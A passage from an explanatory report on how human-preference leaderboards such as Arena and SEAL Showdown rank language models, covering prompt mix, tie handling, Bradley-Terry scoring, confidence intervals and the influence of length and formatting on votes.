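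The mix of prompts also changes over time. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and since 12 May it has counted those votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these prompts are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding or detailed instructions. A model's score can therefore change even if its answers and the voters' tastes stay the same.

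When Scale AI added the reasoning version of GPT-5 to Showdown, the model ranked far below its position on most benchmarks. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* describes a follow-up in which people wrote prompts specifically to reveal differences between GPT-5 and other models. Over 846 comparisons, GPT-5 lost to eleven of its twelve opponents, winning between 25% and 46% of the time against those eleven. It did not clearly do better on coding prompts either. The everyday nature of Showdown's prompts therefore does not explain GPT-5's low ranking.

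Many everyday prompts are so easy that two good models answer them about equally well, so testers often filter for difficulty. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) used a language model to check more than a million Arena prompts against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. They counted a prompt as hard if it met at least six. About 20% of the prompts qualified, and by late 2025 the share was about a third.

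This filter changes the subject matter of the prompts as well as their difficulty. A request for a precise nutrient solution recipe for growing lettuce met six criteria, while a request for the opening of a story about a man who arrives in 1930s America with an iPhone met three. Fiction rarely calls for technical accuracy, so a story prompt would have to meet all six other criteria to pass, however hard the story is to write well. A ranking on hard prompts therefore gives little weight to the kind of task on which o1-preview did worst.

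### How much rankings change with the prompt

Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately for each of 53 topics and compared these rankings with the overall one. The rankings were almost the same for home maintenance and a few other topics, with a rank correlation above 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 contests and lost 30.

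Some of this variation must be noise, because topics with few votes have unreliable rankings. But noise is unlikely to lift three models from the same company at once, and could hardly produce 138 wins against 30 losses. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which uses the same collection of votes, found that the type of prompt affects the ranking's margin of error as well as its order. A model can clearly lead on one type of prompt but be impossible to separate from its rivals on another.

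The language of the prompts may matter more than their topic. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings to different groups of Arena votes and found that rankings varied much more by language than by task. xAI's Grok 4 was in the top five overall but last of 52 models for the language family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The size of the effect is hard to judge because some groups had as few as 50 votes, and the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. A ranking fitted to so few votes will match them closely whatever the voters' tastes are. Still, a test in one language could easily miss real differences in another, and OpenAI did not report which languages its 2024 prompts were in.

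### What makes a prompt "expert"

In November 2025 Arena introduced a stricter filter than the one for hard prompts. It uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to estimate from the prompt alone whether it shows the reasoning and framing of an expert in the field. About 5.5% of prompts pass. Most of these also count as hard, and the rest tend to be advanced but non-technical, such as a question about the communication failures behind a railway incident.

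The label applies only to the prompt. Arena does not check voters' qualifications, so its later description of these prompts as coming "from expert users" overstates what the method shows. One prompt that passed asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it helps to prove that Nash equilibria exist. An economist might ask this, but so might a student who would then vote on two answers without being able to check either. Experts can also write prompts that do not pass. If an economics professor asked how to get rid of algae in an aquarium, one of the prompts that failed, the vote would not be counted as an expert one. LMArena acknowledges that its labels are noisier than those of human experts would be.

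Votes on these prompts separate the models more clearly. With equal numbers of votes, the scores of the top 30 models covered a range of 84 points on expert prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 56 on all prompts. If most voters couldn't judge the answers and chose at random, the scores would be closer together. But a wide range could also arise if voters who can't check an answer all respond to the same outward signs of expertise.

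The choice of prompts had a large effect on GPT-4o's rank. The March 2025 version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o ranked seventh when LMArena reweighted its votes so that eight occupational categories counted equally, but it was not in the top 30 on expert prompts.

### Arena's analysis of 139 models

Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares each model's score on expert prompts with its general score, using data from 1 December 2025. It covers 139 models with general scores of at least 1300, 42 of them reasoning models. All scores include style control, a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

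| Model or group | Expert score minus general score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning off | +85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning on | about +52 |
| Median reasoning model | +15 |
| DeepSeek-R1, two versions | −1 to −6 |
| Median non-reasoning model | −9 |
| o1-preview | −11 |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | −18 |
| Other GPT-4o versions | −29 to −39 |

The numbers measure how a model's standing changes from general to expert prompts, so a model that gains on expert prompts can still rank below one that drops. Claude Opus 4.5 without reasoning was 5 points behind Grok 4.1 on general prompts and 105 points ahead on expert prompts. On Arena's scale, a 5-point gap is an almost even match, while a 105-point lead means winning about 65% of the time.

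The typical difference is much smaller. If a reasoning and a non-reasoning model were equal on general prompts, the 24-point gap between the medians would give the reasoning model about 53% of the votes on expert prompts. The 2024 pair, o1-preview and GPT-4o, both lost points on expert prompts, but most versions of GPT-4o lost 18 to 28 more than o1-preview did, so these prompts still favoured o1-preview. Its advantage over ChatGPT-4o-latest grew by only 7 points.

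Model age could also explain the 24-point gap, because reasoning models are newer on average and newer models generally did better on expert prompts. OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 models gained between 14 and 35 points, while its GPT-4 family lost between 13 and 39. The earliest reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, did not gain. An Arena score is relative to the other models, so an old model can lose points on difficult prompts because newer models handle them better.

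Comparing models from the same company removes only some of the differences between them. Google's reasoning models gained 16 points on average, while its other models lost 29. But the other models include the small, freely downloadable Gemma models, which lost between 33 and 70 points, so much of the gap may reflect model size rather than reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.5 gained more with reasoning off than on, but the 33-point difference between the two versions could easily be chance, so it is a weaker counterexample than it looks. Anthropic had released the model only a week before the date of the data, and only one prompt in eighteen counts as expert. A month earlier, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was new, its expert scores had margins of error of 26 points with reasoning on and 36 with it off. The largest gain among 139 models is also likely to be partly luck.

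### Sixty pairs of short stories

Filtering prompts for difficulty and expertise excludes most creative writing. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, and other institutions, directly tested creative writing by models including GPT-4o.

The researchers chose 20 story premises. Five came from Reedsy, a site for writers. The other fifteen were popular posts from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, all posted after the training data of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 ended. In one premise, a dragon kidnaps a maid instead of a princess and comes home to find its treasure neatly sorted.

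The researchers generated three pairs of stories from each premise. Two pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, once with GPT-5 at a setting where its reasoning length varied automatically and once at high effort. The third compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model. Both models in a pair received the same instructions, with a target of 500 words. The researchers generated a story up to ten times to get one between 400 and 600 words.

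Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read all 60 pairs of stories. The researchers picked them from 70 applicants for their English, their interest in the research and their experience of reviewing short stories, trained them online and paid them $100 each. The readers saw the two stories in each pair side by side, unlabelled and in random order. They had to choose one on each of five qualities and then one overall, and could not declare a tie.

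| Share of votes for the reasoning model | GPT-5 (automatic) v. GPT-4o | GPT-5 (high effort) v. GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 v. DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 60.0% | 62.9% | 42.9% |
| Authenticity | 55.7% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Empathy | 68.6% | 69.3% | 52.9% |
| Engagement | 58.6% | 65.0% | 39.3% |
| Provoking emotion | 70.7% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Narrative complexity | 55.0% | 52.9% | 58.6% |

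Each figure is based on 140 votes, and none of the three overall results is clearly different from an even split. The readers tended to find R1's stories more moving and more complex than V3's but less engaging, and they leaned towards V3 overall.

GPT-5 led in empathy even though the ChatGPT users who wanted GPT-4o back had praised GPT-4o's warmth. Those users were describing how the model talked to them, whereas the readers were judging the empathy in a story. The story premises also limit comparison with OpenAI's 2024 result, which concerned "personal writing". A model that writes well about dragons and vampires may write a bad eulogy.

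The readers agreed barely more often than chance. Any two of them preferred the same story 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged 0.070 over the six questions.

The researchers attribute this mainly to real differences in taste, but their two pieces of evidence are weak. All seven readers agreed on three of the pairs, but seven people tossing coins would all agree on about one pair in 60, so three is not many more than chance would give. Most readers' overall choices also matched their own answers on at least one of the five qualities, but a reader who picked a favourite on a whim could have looked just as consistent by then marking it higher on everything else.

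The differences between individual readers are better evidence. One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 37%. A reader choosing at random would almost never reach 80% over 60 pairs, so at least one reader had a definite preference for something the reasoning models did. It is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement was taste, because no reader judged the same pair twice and readers with no preference still had to pick a story.

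The researchers also built an LLM judge from several language models and tuned it on 97 older stories that people had rated. It scored each story on its own, from 1 to 5 on each of the five qualities, and the story with the higher average won. The judge chose the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), while the readers gave reasoning models 55.2% of their votes.

These two percentages exaggerate the difference. The judge cast one vote per pair, so a small but steady advantage in its scores would win nearly every pair. It would have been fairer to compare the judge's vote with the majority vote of the seven readers in each pair. But the judge also chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs, although the readers leaned the other way, and it matched their overall preference in only 30% of the DeepSeek comparisons. A developer relying on the judge would have concluded that reasoning almost always improves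 fiction.

### Separating reasoning from other differences

Even a decisive win for GPT-5 over GPT-4o would not have shown that reasoning improves stories. OpenAI released the two models 15 months apart, and they probably differ in training data, architecture and training on human feedback as well as in reasoning. GPT-5's sentences were also 6.5 words shorter on average, and readers favoured it most in the pairs where its sentences were shortest relative to GPT-4o's. The shorter sentences might be a side effect of training the model to reason, or OpenAI might have wanted a plainer style. The comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o has the same weakness, so its results by domain do not by themselves show that the chain of thought caused the differences.

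A closer comparison uses two models built from the same base model, which developers train on a large body of text before training it further to make it useful. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, as do the "think" and "instruct" versions of Olmo 3.1, which *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares on logic problems. Sharing a base model rules out differences in its size and original training data. But R1's further training used different data and rewarded different behaviour, and it changed the model's style as well as its reasoning. Any of these changes could explain V3's lead in the stories.

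Some comparisons vary how much a single model reasons. GPT-5's style-adjusted rank in Showdown was 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. In the short-story test, GPT-5 wrote about 1.5 times as much intermediate text at high effort as on the automatic setting, and gained 2.9 percentage points, or four votes out of 140. Scale also compared Claude models with reasoning on and off, and found that reasoning helped mainly on harder prompts.

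These comparisons use the same model at different reasoning settings, so they isolate the effect of reasoning longer before answering. They cannot show how training a model to reason changes its writing, because the effects of that training remain even when the model reasons briefly or not at all. For example, if the training makes prose flatter at every setting, a comparison between settings would not show it.

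Researchers can make a more controlled comparison by training the models themselves, so that both start out the same. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one large model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. They then trained one copy of each smaller model on the answers with reasoning and another on the answers without it. With general training data, the reasoning copy of the largest of these models was more accurate than the other copy on open-ended mathematics (74.7% against 53.6%) and on general open-ended tasks such as answering questions about a text (74.2% against 66.1%). The larger gain in mathematics fits the pattern OpenAI reported in 2024.

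Some differences remain even in this experiment. The large model probably gave better answers with its reasoning on, so the copy trained on those answers may have learned from better examples as well as from the reasoning. Boizard and colleagues also used language models to judge accuracy and did not ask people which answers they preferred. A preference test could ask readers to compare stories by copies trained in the same way. It would probably have to use small models, because *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports that no publicly documented frontier model allows such a comparison. Small models may write weak stories with or without reasoning, so the result might not apply to the models people use.

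## How votes become scores

A preference test produces a list of votes, and a published figure such as "56%" or "1,335 points" summarises that list. The tester has to decide how to count ties, how to combine results against different opponents and how to estimate the margin of error, and each of these decisions can change the conclusion.

### Three ways to count a tie

A tester can leave ties out, count each as half a win or count only outright wins, and the choice can reverse the order of two models. Suppose two reasoning models, A and B, each face the same chat model on 100 prompts, with these invented results:

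| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses, ties | 40, 20, 40 | 56, 40, 4 |
| Win rate with ties left out | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Win rate with a tie as half a win | 60% | 58% |
| Win rate with only outright wins counted | 40% | 56% |

Model A's win rate is eight percentage points higher than B's when ties are left out, two points higher when ties count as half-wins, and 16 points lower when only outright wins count. Leaving ties out instead of counting them as half-wins moves a model's win rate further from 50%, but never to the other side of it.

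Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that 30% to 40% of the votes in three public Arena datasets were ties. Models with similar ratings were barely more likely to tie than models with different ratings. The prompt mattered more, and ties were 37% more likely on very easy prompts and 35% more likely on prompts with a highly objective answer. These figures rely on difficulty and subjectivity labels that GPT-4.1 gave to 3,000 prompts. Rating systems predicted votes 1% to 3% better, in relative terms, when they ignored ties while updating scores.

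A tie may show only that the prompt was easy. If a mathematics test contains many simple sums, both models will get them right, and counting those ties as half-wins will pull a reasoning model's win rate towards 50%. Leaving ties out gives its win rate on prompts where raters saw a difference. Arena's visitors can also choose "both are bad". They probably do this more often on hard prompts than on easy ones, so counting these votes as ordinary ties loses information.

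Arena now handles ties in two ways. In its ordinary comparisons, visitors can declare a tie. In the one-model chats that it turns into comparisons, Arena discards the vote if the user skips, so every vote it keeps from these chats favours one side.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A win rate against one opponent can't rank fifty models, because some opponents are harder to beat than others and many pairs rarely meet. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each AI model a single strength. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of models A and B, then

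P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

where e is about 2.718. Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing.

A computer fits the strengths by starting with a guess and using the formula to calculate how probable each vote was. It then adjusts the strengths to make the whole set of votes as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. If there are only two models, the fitted strengths reproduce the win rate between them.

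With three or more models, the fitted strengths usually can't match every pairwise result exactly. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A beats C in 60 of 100. The first two results imply that A should beat C 69% of the time, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 wins per loss). The fitted strengths predict 57% for A against B, 57% for B against C and 63% for A against C. These predictions give A its correct total of 120 wins, but none matches the 60% in the actual votes.

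Public rankings usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten wins per loss. A win rate *p* corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)) points:

| Win rate | Lead in points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 24 | Extra gain of the median reasoning model on Arena's expert prompts |
| 56% | 42 | o3-mini against o1-mini |
| 60% | 70 | GPT-5 (automatic) against GPT-4o in short stories |
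| 67.8% | 129 | GPT-5 pro against GPT-5 with ordinary reasoning |
| 91% | 400 | |

The conversion does not make these tests comparable in any other way. OpenAI's experts and Arena's visitors judged different prompts, so 42 points in one test may not equal 42 points in the other.

The basic formula doesn't account for ties, so Arena counts each one as half a win and half a loss. A predicted win rate of 56% therefore includes half of the ties. If 30% of votes are ties, that 56% means the stronger model wins 41% of the time, ties 30% and loses 29%.

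Arena originally used running Elo scores, which depend on the order of the votes and give recent votes more weight. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that these scores never settle on the true strengths, whereas a fit to all the votes together does if true strengths exist. Arena kept the Elo scale but switched to Bradley-Terry because, according to Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, it gives better statistical estimates.

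A study described in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, so it weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often it shows that pair. If A meets B nine times as often as it meets C, each vote on A against C counts nine times as much as a vote on A against B. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says this keeps the scores unbiased regardless of how pairs are sampled. However, weighting cannot replace missing votes, and a few heavily weighted votes can make a score less precise.

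### How many votes are enough

Even a perfect counting rule leaves the luck of which raters and prompts ended up in the sample. For a win rate *p* from *n* independent votes, the usual 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a test were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true win rate. A 56% win rate from 100 votes has an interval of 46% to 66%, which corresponds to a range from 26 Elo points behind to 113 ahead. With 500 votes, the interval is 52% to 60%, or 11 to 73 points ahead. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many votes.

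The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model wins 20 of 20 comparisons, the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval instead, which gives about 84% to 100% here. For 56 wins in 100, the two methods differ by less than half a percentage point.

Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If a model wins half of 1,000 independent votes, its score has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, even if its opponents' strengths are known exactly. This is nearly as large as the 24-point gap in the table, so a small gap between two newly listed models could easily be due to chance.

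To show this uncertainty, Arena gives each model a range of ranks as well as a single rank. A model's best possible rank counts only the models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst possible rank also counts those whose intervals overlap its own. This rule is cautious. If two models are 15 points apart and each score has a margin of 10 points, their intervals overlap. But if the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is only about 14 points, so the difference is probably real.

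### Votes that share a rater or a prompt

These calculations assume that the votes are independent, but votes from the same rater usually aren't. A rater who dislikes short sentences will count them against the same model on many prompts. Votes on the same prompt are also related, since one model may write an unusually good answer that most raters prefer. In both cases, extra votes add less information than the same number of independent votes would.

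Suppose 25 raters cast 20 votes each, and the correlation between two votes by the same rater is 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of votes by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 500 votes carry about as much information as 172 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval around a 56% win rate then widens from 52%–60% to 49%–63%, which includes an even split.

Two versions of the short-story paper show how much this can matter in practice. In the comparison with GPT-4o, GPT-5 at its automatic setting received 84 of the 140 votes that seven readers cast on 20 pairs of stories, or 60.0%. The two versions of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* agree on the votes but give very different intervals:

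| Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 140 votes treated as independent | 51.9% to 68.1% |
| September 2026 version | 52.6% to 69.5% |
| November 2026 version | 43.4% to 77.5% |
| Average of the seven readers' win rates | 41.7% to 78.3% |

The first and last rows are simple checks calculated from the published votes. Both versions of the paper describe the same statistical model:

log-odds of choosing GPT-5 = β₀ + *u* + *v*

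Here β₀ is the overall tendency, *u* is the effect of the pair of stories, and *v* is the effect of the reader. The method estimates how much pairs and readers vary, and a correct fit should widen the interval to reflect that variation. Yet the September interval is hardly wider than the one calculated without accounting for readers.

This interval is too narrow because the readers differed more than chance would explain. They chose GPT-5 in 30%, 50%, 55%, 55%, 60%, 80% and 90% of pairs. If all seven had the same underlying preference, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 20 votes each, but the actual standard deviation is about 20. Treating the seven win rates as seven observations gives the interval in the last row of the table, which is close to the November result. By this calculation, the 140 votes carry only about as much information as 43 independent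 votes.

The November version fitted the model by maximum likelihood and derived the interval by checking how well other values of β₀ would fit the votes. It estimated no variation between pairs but considerable variation between readers. The September version does not name its fitting method, so the cause of the difference remains uncertain. Its software may have estimated the overall tendency as if each reader's leaning were already known. That would give an interval about as narrow as the published one, because it leaves out the uncertainty over which seven readers took part.

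The conclusion depends on which interval is used. The September interval indicates that readers preferred GPT-5, but the November interval is compatible with an even split or a modest preference for GPT-4o. The November interval is the better guide to what other readers would choose.

The November version also reports an analysis that kept all seven readers but repeatedly drew new samples from the 20 pairs. GPT-5 came out ahead in 99.9% of the samples, so these seven people would very probably prefer it on similar stories too. The remaining uncertainty is about whether other readers would agree, and adding more stories would do little to reduce it. A better test would use more readers, even if each read fewer stories.

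This problem affects Arena less because its votes come from many people, and one person's successive votes usually compare different models. But some visitors vote many times in one session, and Arena's published method treats each vote as a separate observation, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

### What a single strength assumes

A Bradley-Terry score can be precise and still describe a model badly, because it gives each model a single strength. This implies transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The strengths also determine how often A should beat C, as in the 69% calculated earlier.

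Real votes sometimes fit the formula well. In the early Arena data that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues published, GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its contests with an older GPT-4, which won 59% of its contests with Anthropic's Claude 2.1. The formula predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would beat Claude 2.1 about 75% of the time, and it won 76%. Another trio fits less well. Mistral Medium was evenly matched with both the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, so those two should have been evenly matched with each other, but GPT-4 won 59% of their contests. With so many possible trios, a few misses of this size could be due to chance.

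Transitivity can fail even if every rater is consistent. Suppose there are three equally large groups of raters. The first ranks the models A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two groups out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each model wins the same number of votes overall, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% split for every pair, although the preferred model in each pair actually gets 67% of the votes.

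A single score also cannot show when a reasoning model wins in mathematics but loses in personal writing. Separate scores for each category help, but each is based on fewer votes and still averages over the raters.

Arena calculates its intervals with a method that remains valid when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, but each interval covers only the strength that would best fit an unlimited number of similar votes. It doesn't show whether a single strength describes the model well. When one doesn't, the best-fitting strength also depends on which opponents the model faced.

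### Why Arena scores drift

Arena's scores move as its prompts, voters and opponents change. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes some of these changes in about 140,000 released conversations from 17 April to 25 July 2025.

Only differences between models' strengths matter, so LMArena fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and measured the rest against it. If voters begin to ask harder questions and Mixtral does worse on them than other models do, the other models' scores rise. A graph of scores over time would then show improvement in models that nobody had changed.

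The shares of hard prompts and coding prompts rose substantially, while those of mathematics and creative writing prompts fell. Slightly more than half of the recent prompts were in English, compared with 77% in the data that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described in early 2024. The share of prompts in the "instruction following" category also dropped, but largely because LMArena had started using a stricter language model to sort them.

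A website redesign launched on 27 May 2025 let users continue the conversation with two newly drawn models after a vote. Both models received the winning answer as part of the conversation. After a tie, each received the previous answer from its own side. About 70% of votes were still the first in their session, but one session ran to 118 votes.

Counting follow-up votes lowered the scores of o4-mini and every Gemini model, and raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The win rates of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini fell noticeably after the first vote, while ChatGPT-4o-latest's win rate barely changed. A comparison between these reasoning models and GPT-4o therefore depends partly on whether follow-up votes are counted.

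Part of the effect comes from the earlier answers in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance dropped much less on the second vote when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. LMArena suggests that Gemini models do better when they continue from text written by a Gemini model. But a user who has just voted for a Gemini answer may simply like Gemini's style and so be more likely to vote for it again. The same analysis gave mixed results for OpenAI's models.

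Arena found that in the converted chats it began counting in May 2026, models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier answers in the conversation, or if they appeared on the left. It now estimates both advantages as extra terms in the Bradley-Terry formula, much as it does for style, and removes them from the scores. If sides are assigned at random, a bias towards the left favours no particular model, but it pulls every win rate towards 50%.

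The opponents also change, because Arena adds new models almost every week and retires models that have newer versions or that cheaper models outperform. A retired model's score depends on old votes on old prompts, and only a chain of shared opponents connects the model to the latest ones. o1-preview's score is therefore a poor basis for comparing it with a model released in 2026.

Outsiders can study these changes because Arena publishes part of its votes and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the code that calculates its rankings. Anyone can refit the July 2025 data with only first votes, only English prompts or another tie rule.

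### What to report with a win rate

A reader can interpret a win rate only if the report gives the wins, losses and ties separately, which also lets anyone apply a different tie rule. The report should also state the number of raters and prompts and how the votes were spread among them, because 1,000 votes from five people support a much weaker conclusion than 1,000 from 500 people. A pooled score also needs a date, a reference point and a list of opponents.

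The margin of error also needs an explanation, and *Video2World* (2026), which tests how well coding agents rebuild interactive worlds from videos, gives a good one. Three raters made 81 comparisons each, for 243 votes. The paper counts each "equivalent" or "both poor" vote as half a win, but also reports how many of each there were. It calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the videos and states that it did not resample the raters, so readers know that the intervals apply to these three people. The three agreed on the direction of preference in only 31 of the 81 comparisons.

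OpenAI could have explained o3-mini's 56% in a sentence or two. It could have reported, for example, that 40 experts cast 25 votes each on 500 prompts, with two votes per prompt, and that they preferred o3-mini 460 times, o1-mini 340 times and neither 200 times. With an interval that allowed for differences between experts and between prompts, readers could have judged whether 56% was a clear win.

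## How length, formatting, tone and waiting time affect votes

Reasoning models can differ from chat models in the length, layout and tone of their answers, and in how long they take to respond. They can therefore gain or lose votes for reasons that have little to do with their reasoning, and even a win rate with a narrow margin of error doesn't show why raters preferred one model.

### SEAL Showdown

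Scale AI's ranking, Showdown, offers unusually direct evidence because the company recorded the length, formatting and loading time of the answers in each comparison. Registered users of Scale's chat application can switch between models from many developers at any time. When the application asks for a comparison, one answer comes from the model they were already using and the other from another model that Scale selects. Users can decline only before they see either answer, so they can't skip a comparison because they dislike the answers. Both answers appear at the same time, word by word, without the models' names. The user chooses left, right, "both good" or "both bad". The application then reveals the names and encourages the user to switch to the winner.

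About 60% of these users made three comparisons or fewer, and users with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of the total. Scale AI graded the prompts' difficulty with a language model, which rated most of them as needing no more than a high-school or undergraduate education to answer.

The users were less ordinary than their prompts. Their median age was 31, and only 7.4% were 55 or older. About 32% lived in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Scale reports that 88.6% had a college degree and that more than half had an advanced or professional one. Both figures are too high, because Scale's "college" group includes current students and its "professional" group includes people with a bachelor's degree and a professional job. Scale took this information from users' résumés, which people seldom give to a chatbot company, so many of these users may be annotators who work for Scale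 or have applied to work there.

Length was strongly associated with winning. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and an answer 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. If the side an answer appeared on didn't affect votes, about 13% of these comparisons were ties and the longer answer won about 77% of the rest.

Adding 2,000 tokens to an answer would not necessarily win it that many votes. Since 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, the shorter answer may often have been a refusal or a brief reply to a question that needed a full one. The longest answers also came from Google's Gemini models, which users may have liked for other reasons.

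Formatting put OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage. They often returned plain text instead of Markdown, the symbols that chat applications usually turn into headings, bold text and lists, and Scale showed that text to users unchanged. When Scale adjusted the scores for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth, while o4-mini gained points but stayed twelfth. An application developer could probably have removed much of this disadvantage with one line of instructions to the model, so o3's original rank partly reflects how Scale set it up.

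### Length and formatting in French votes

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed a larger set of votes from the French government's site compar:IA. It contained 137,293 votes on French conversations, excluding ties. For each vote, they reconstructed the text the user could see when voting, which left out any hidden chain of thought. They estimated how much each feature of an answer raised its odds of winning, controlling for differences in strength between models.

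Using more bold text was associated with 29% higher odds of winning before adjusting for how much people liked each model overall, and 11% higher odds after the adjustment. Much of the raw association arose because the models people liked also used more bold.

The estimate for each feature also depends on which others are in the calculation:

| Feature | Estimated alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
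|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |

Each figure is the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation between the two answers. An 11% increase raises the win rate in an even match from 50% to 52.6%. The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have headings, lists and bold text, and one can't tell from the votes which of these the user liked.

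Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In the calculation with formatting alone, it raised the odds of winning by 30.1% when people voted after one message and by 7.4% when they voted later. Voters who have seen more of both models may rely less on layout. But users decide whether to continue, so people with long conversations may have different tastes or questions.

Reasoning models differ in style, so formatting can help one and hurt another. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 76th to 63rd place, while gpt-oss-120b, the company's openly available reasoning model, fell from 37th to 56th.

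### Position on the screen

Raters may favour whichever answer they read first. The answer on the left had an advantage in Arena's converted chats but not in the French votes, where it won 49.94% of the time. People in the middle of a task may read the left answer, find it good enough and move on, while people who came to compare models read both.

If raters chose the left answer in 53% of evenly matched pairs, a reasoning model that was always on the left would appear to have a small lead. Random placement prevents this. Showdown's calculation also includes a term for being on the left and another for being the model the user was already talking to.

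### The style-control regression

Style control adds terms for the appearance of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + …))

As before, *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models. Each *z* measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, such as length. Each coefficient γ (gamma) shows how strongly that feature is associated with winning. A computer fits the strengths and coefficients to the votes together.

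For length, Arena's version divides the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then rescales the result so that coefficients for different features are comparable. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced the method to Arena, reported coefficients of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text.

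Suppose A's answers have 900 tokens and six bold phrases, and B's have 300 tokens and two. The difference divided by the total is 0.5 for both length (600 / 1,200) and bold (4 / 8). If one standard deviation is 0.25 for length and 0.5 for bold, then *z* is 2 for length and 1 for bold. The style terms add up to 2 × 0.249 + 1 × 0.019 = 0.517. If the two models were equally strong, A would get 63% of the votes.

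If A wins 70% of the votes, its lead without style control is 147 points on the Elo scale. The style terms account for 90 of those points, leaving an adjusted lead of 57. The formula predicts that A would win 58% of the votes if the two models' answers had the same length and amount of bold text.

The calculation can estimate the length coefficient because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are longer than usual relative to their opponents', the calculation attributes the extra wins to length. OpenAI did not publish the lengths of the answers in its 2024 test of o1-preview against GPT-4o, so nobody outside the company can make this adjustment.

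### How Arena's rankings changed

LMSYS, the group that then ran Arena, published the first adjusted rankings on 28 August 2024, two weeks before o1-preview came out:

| Model | All prompts: before → after | Hard prompts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
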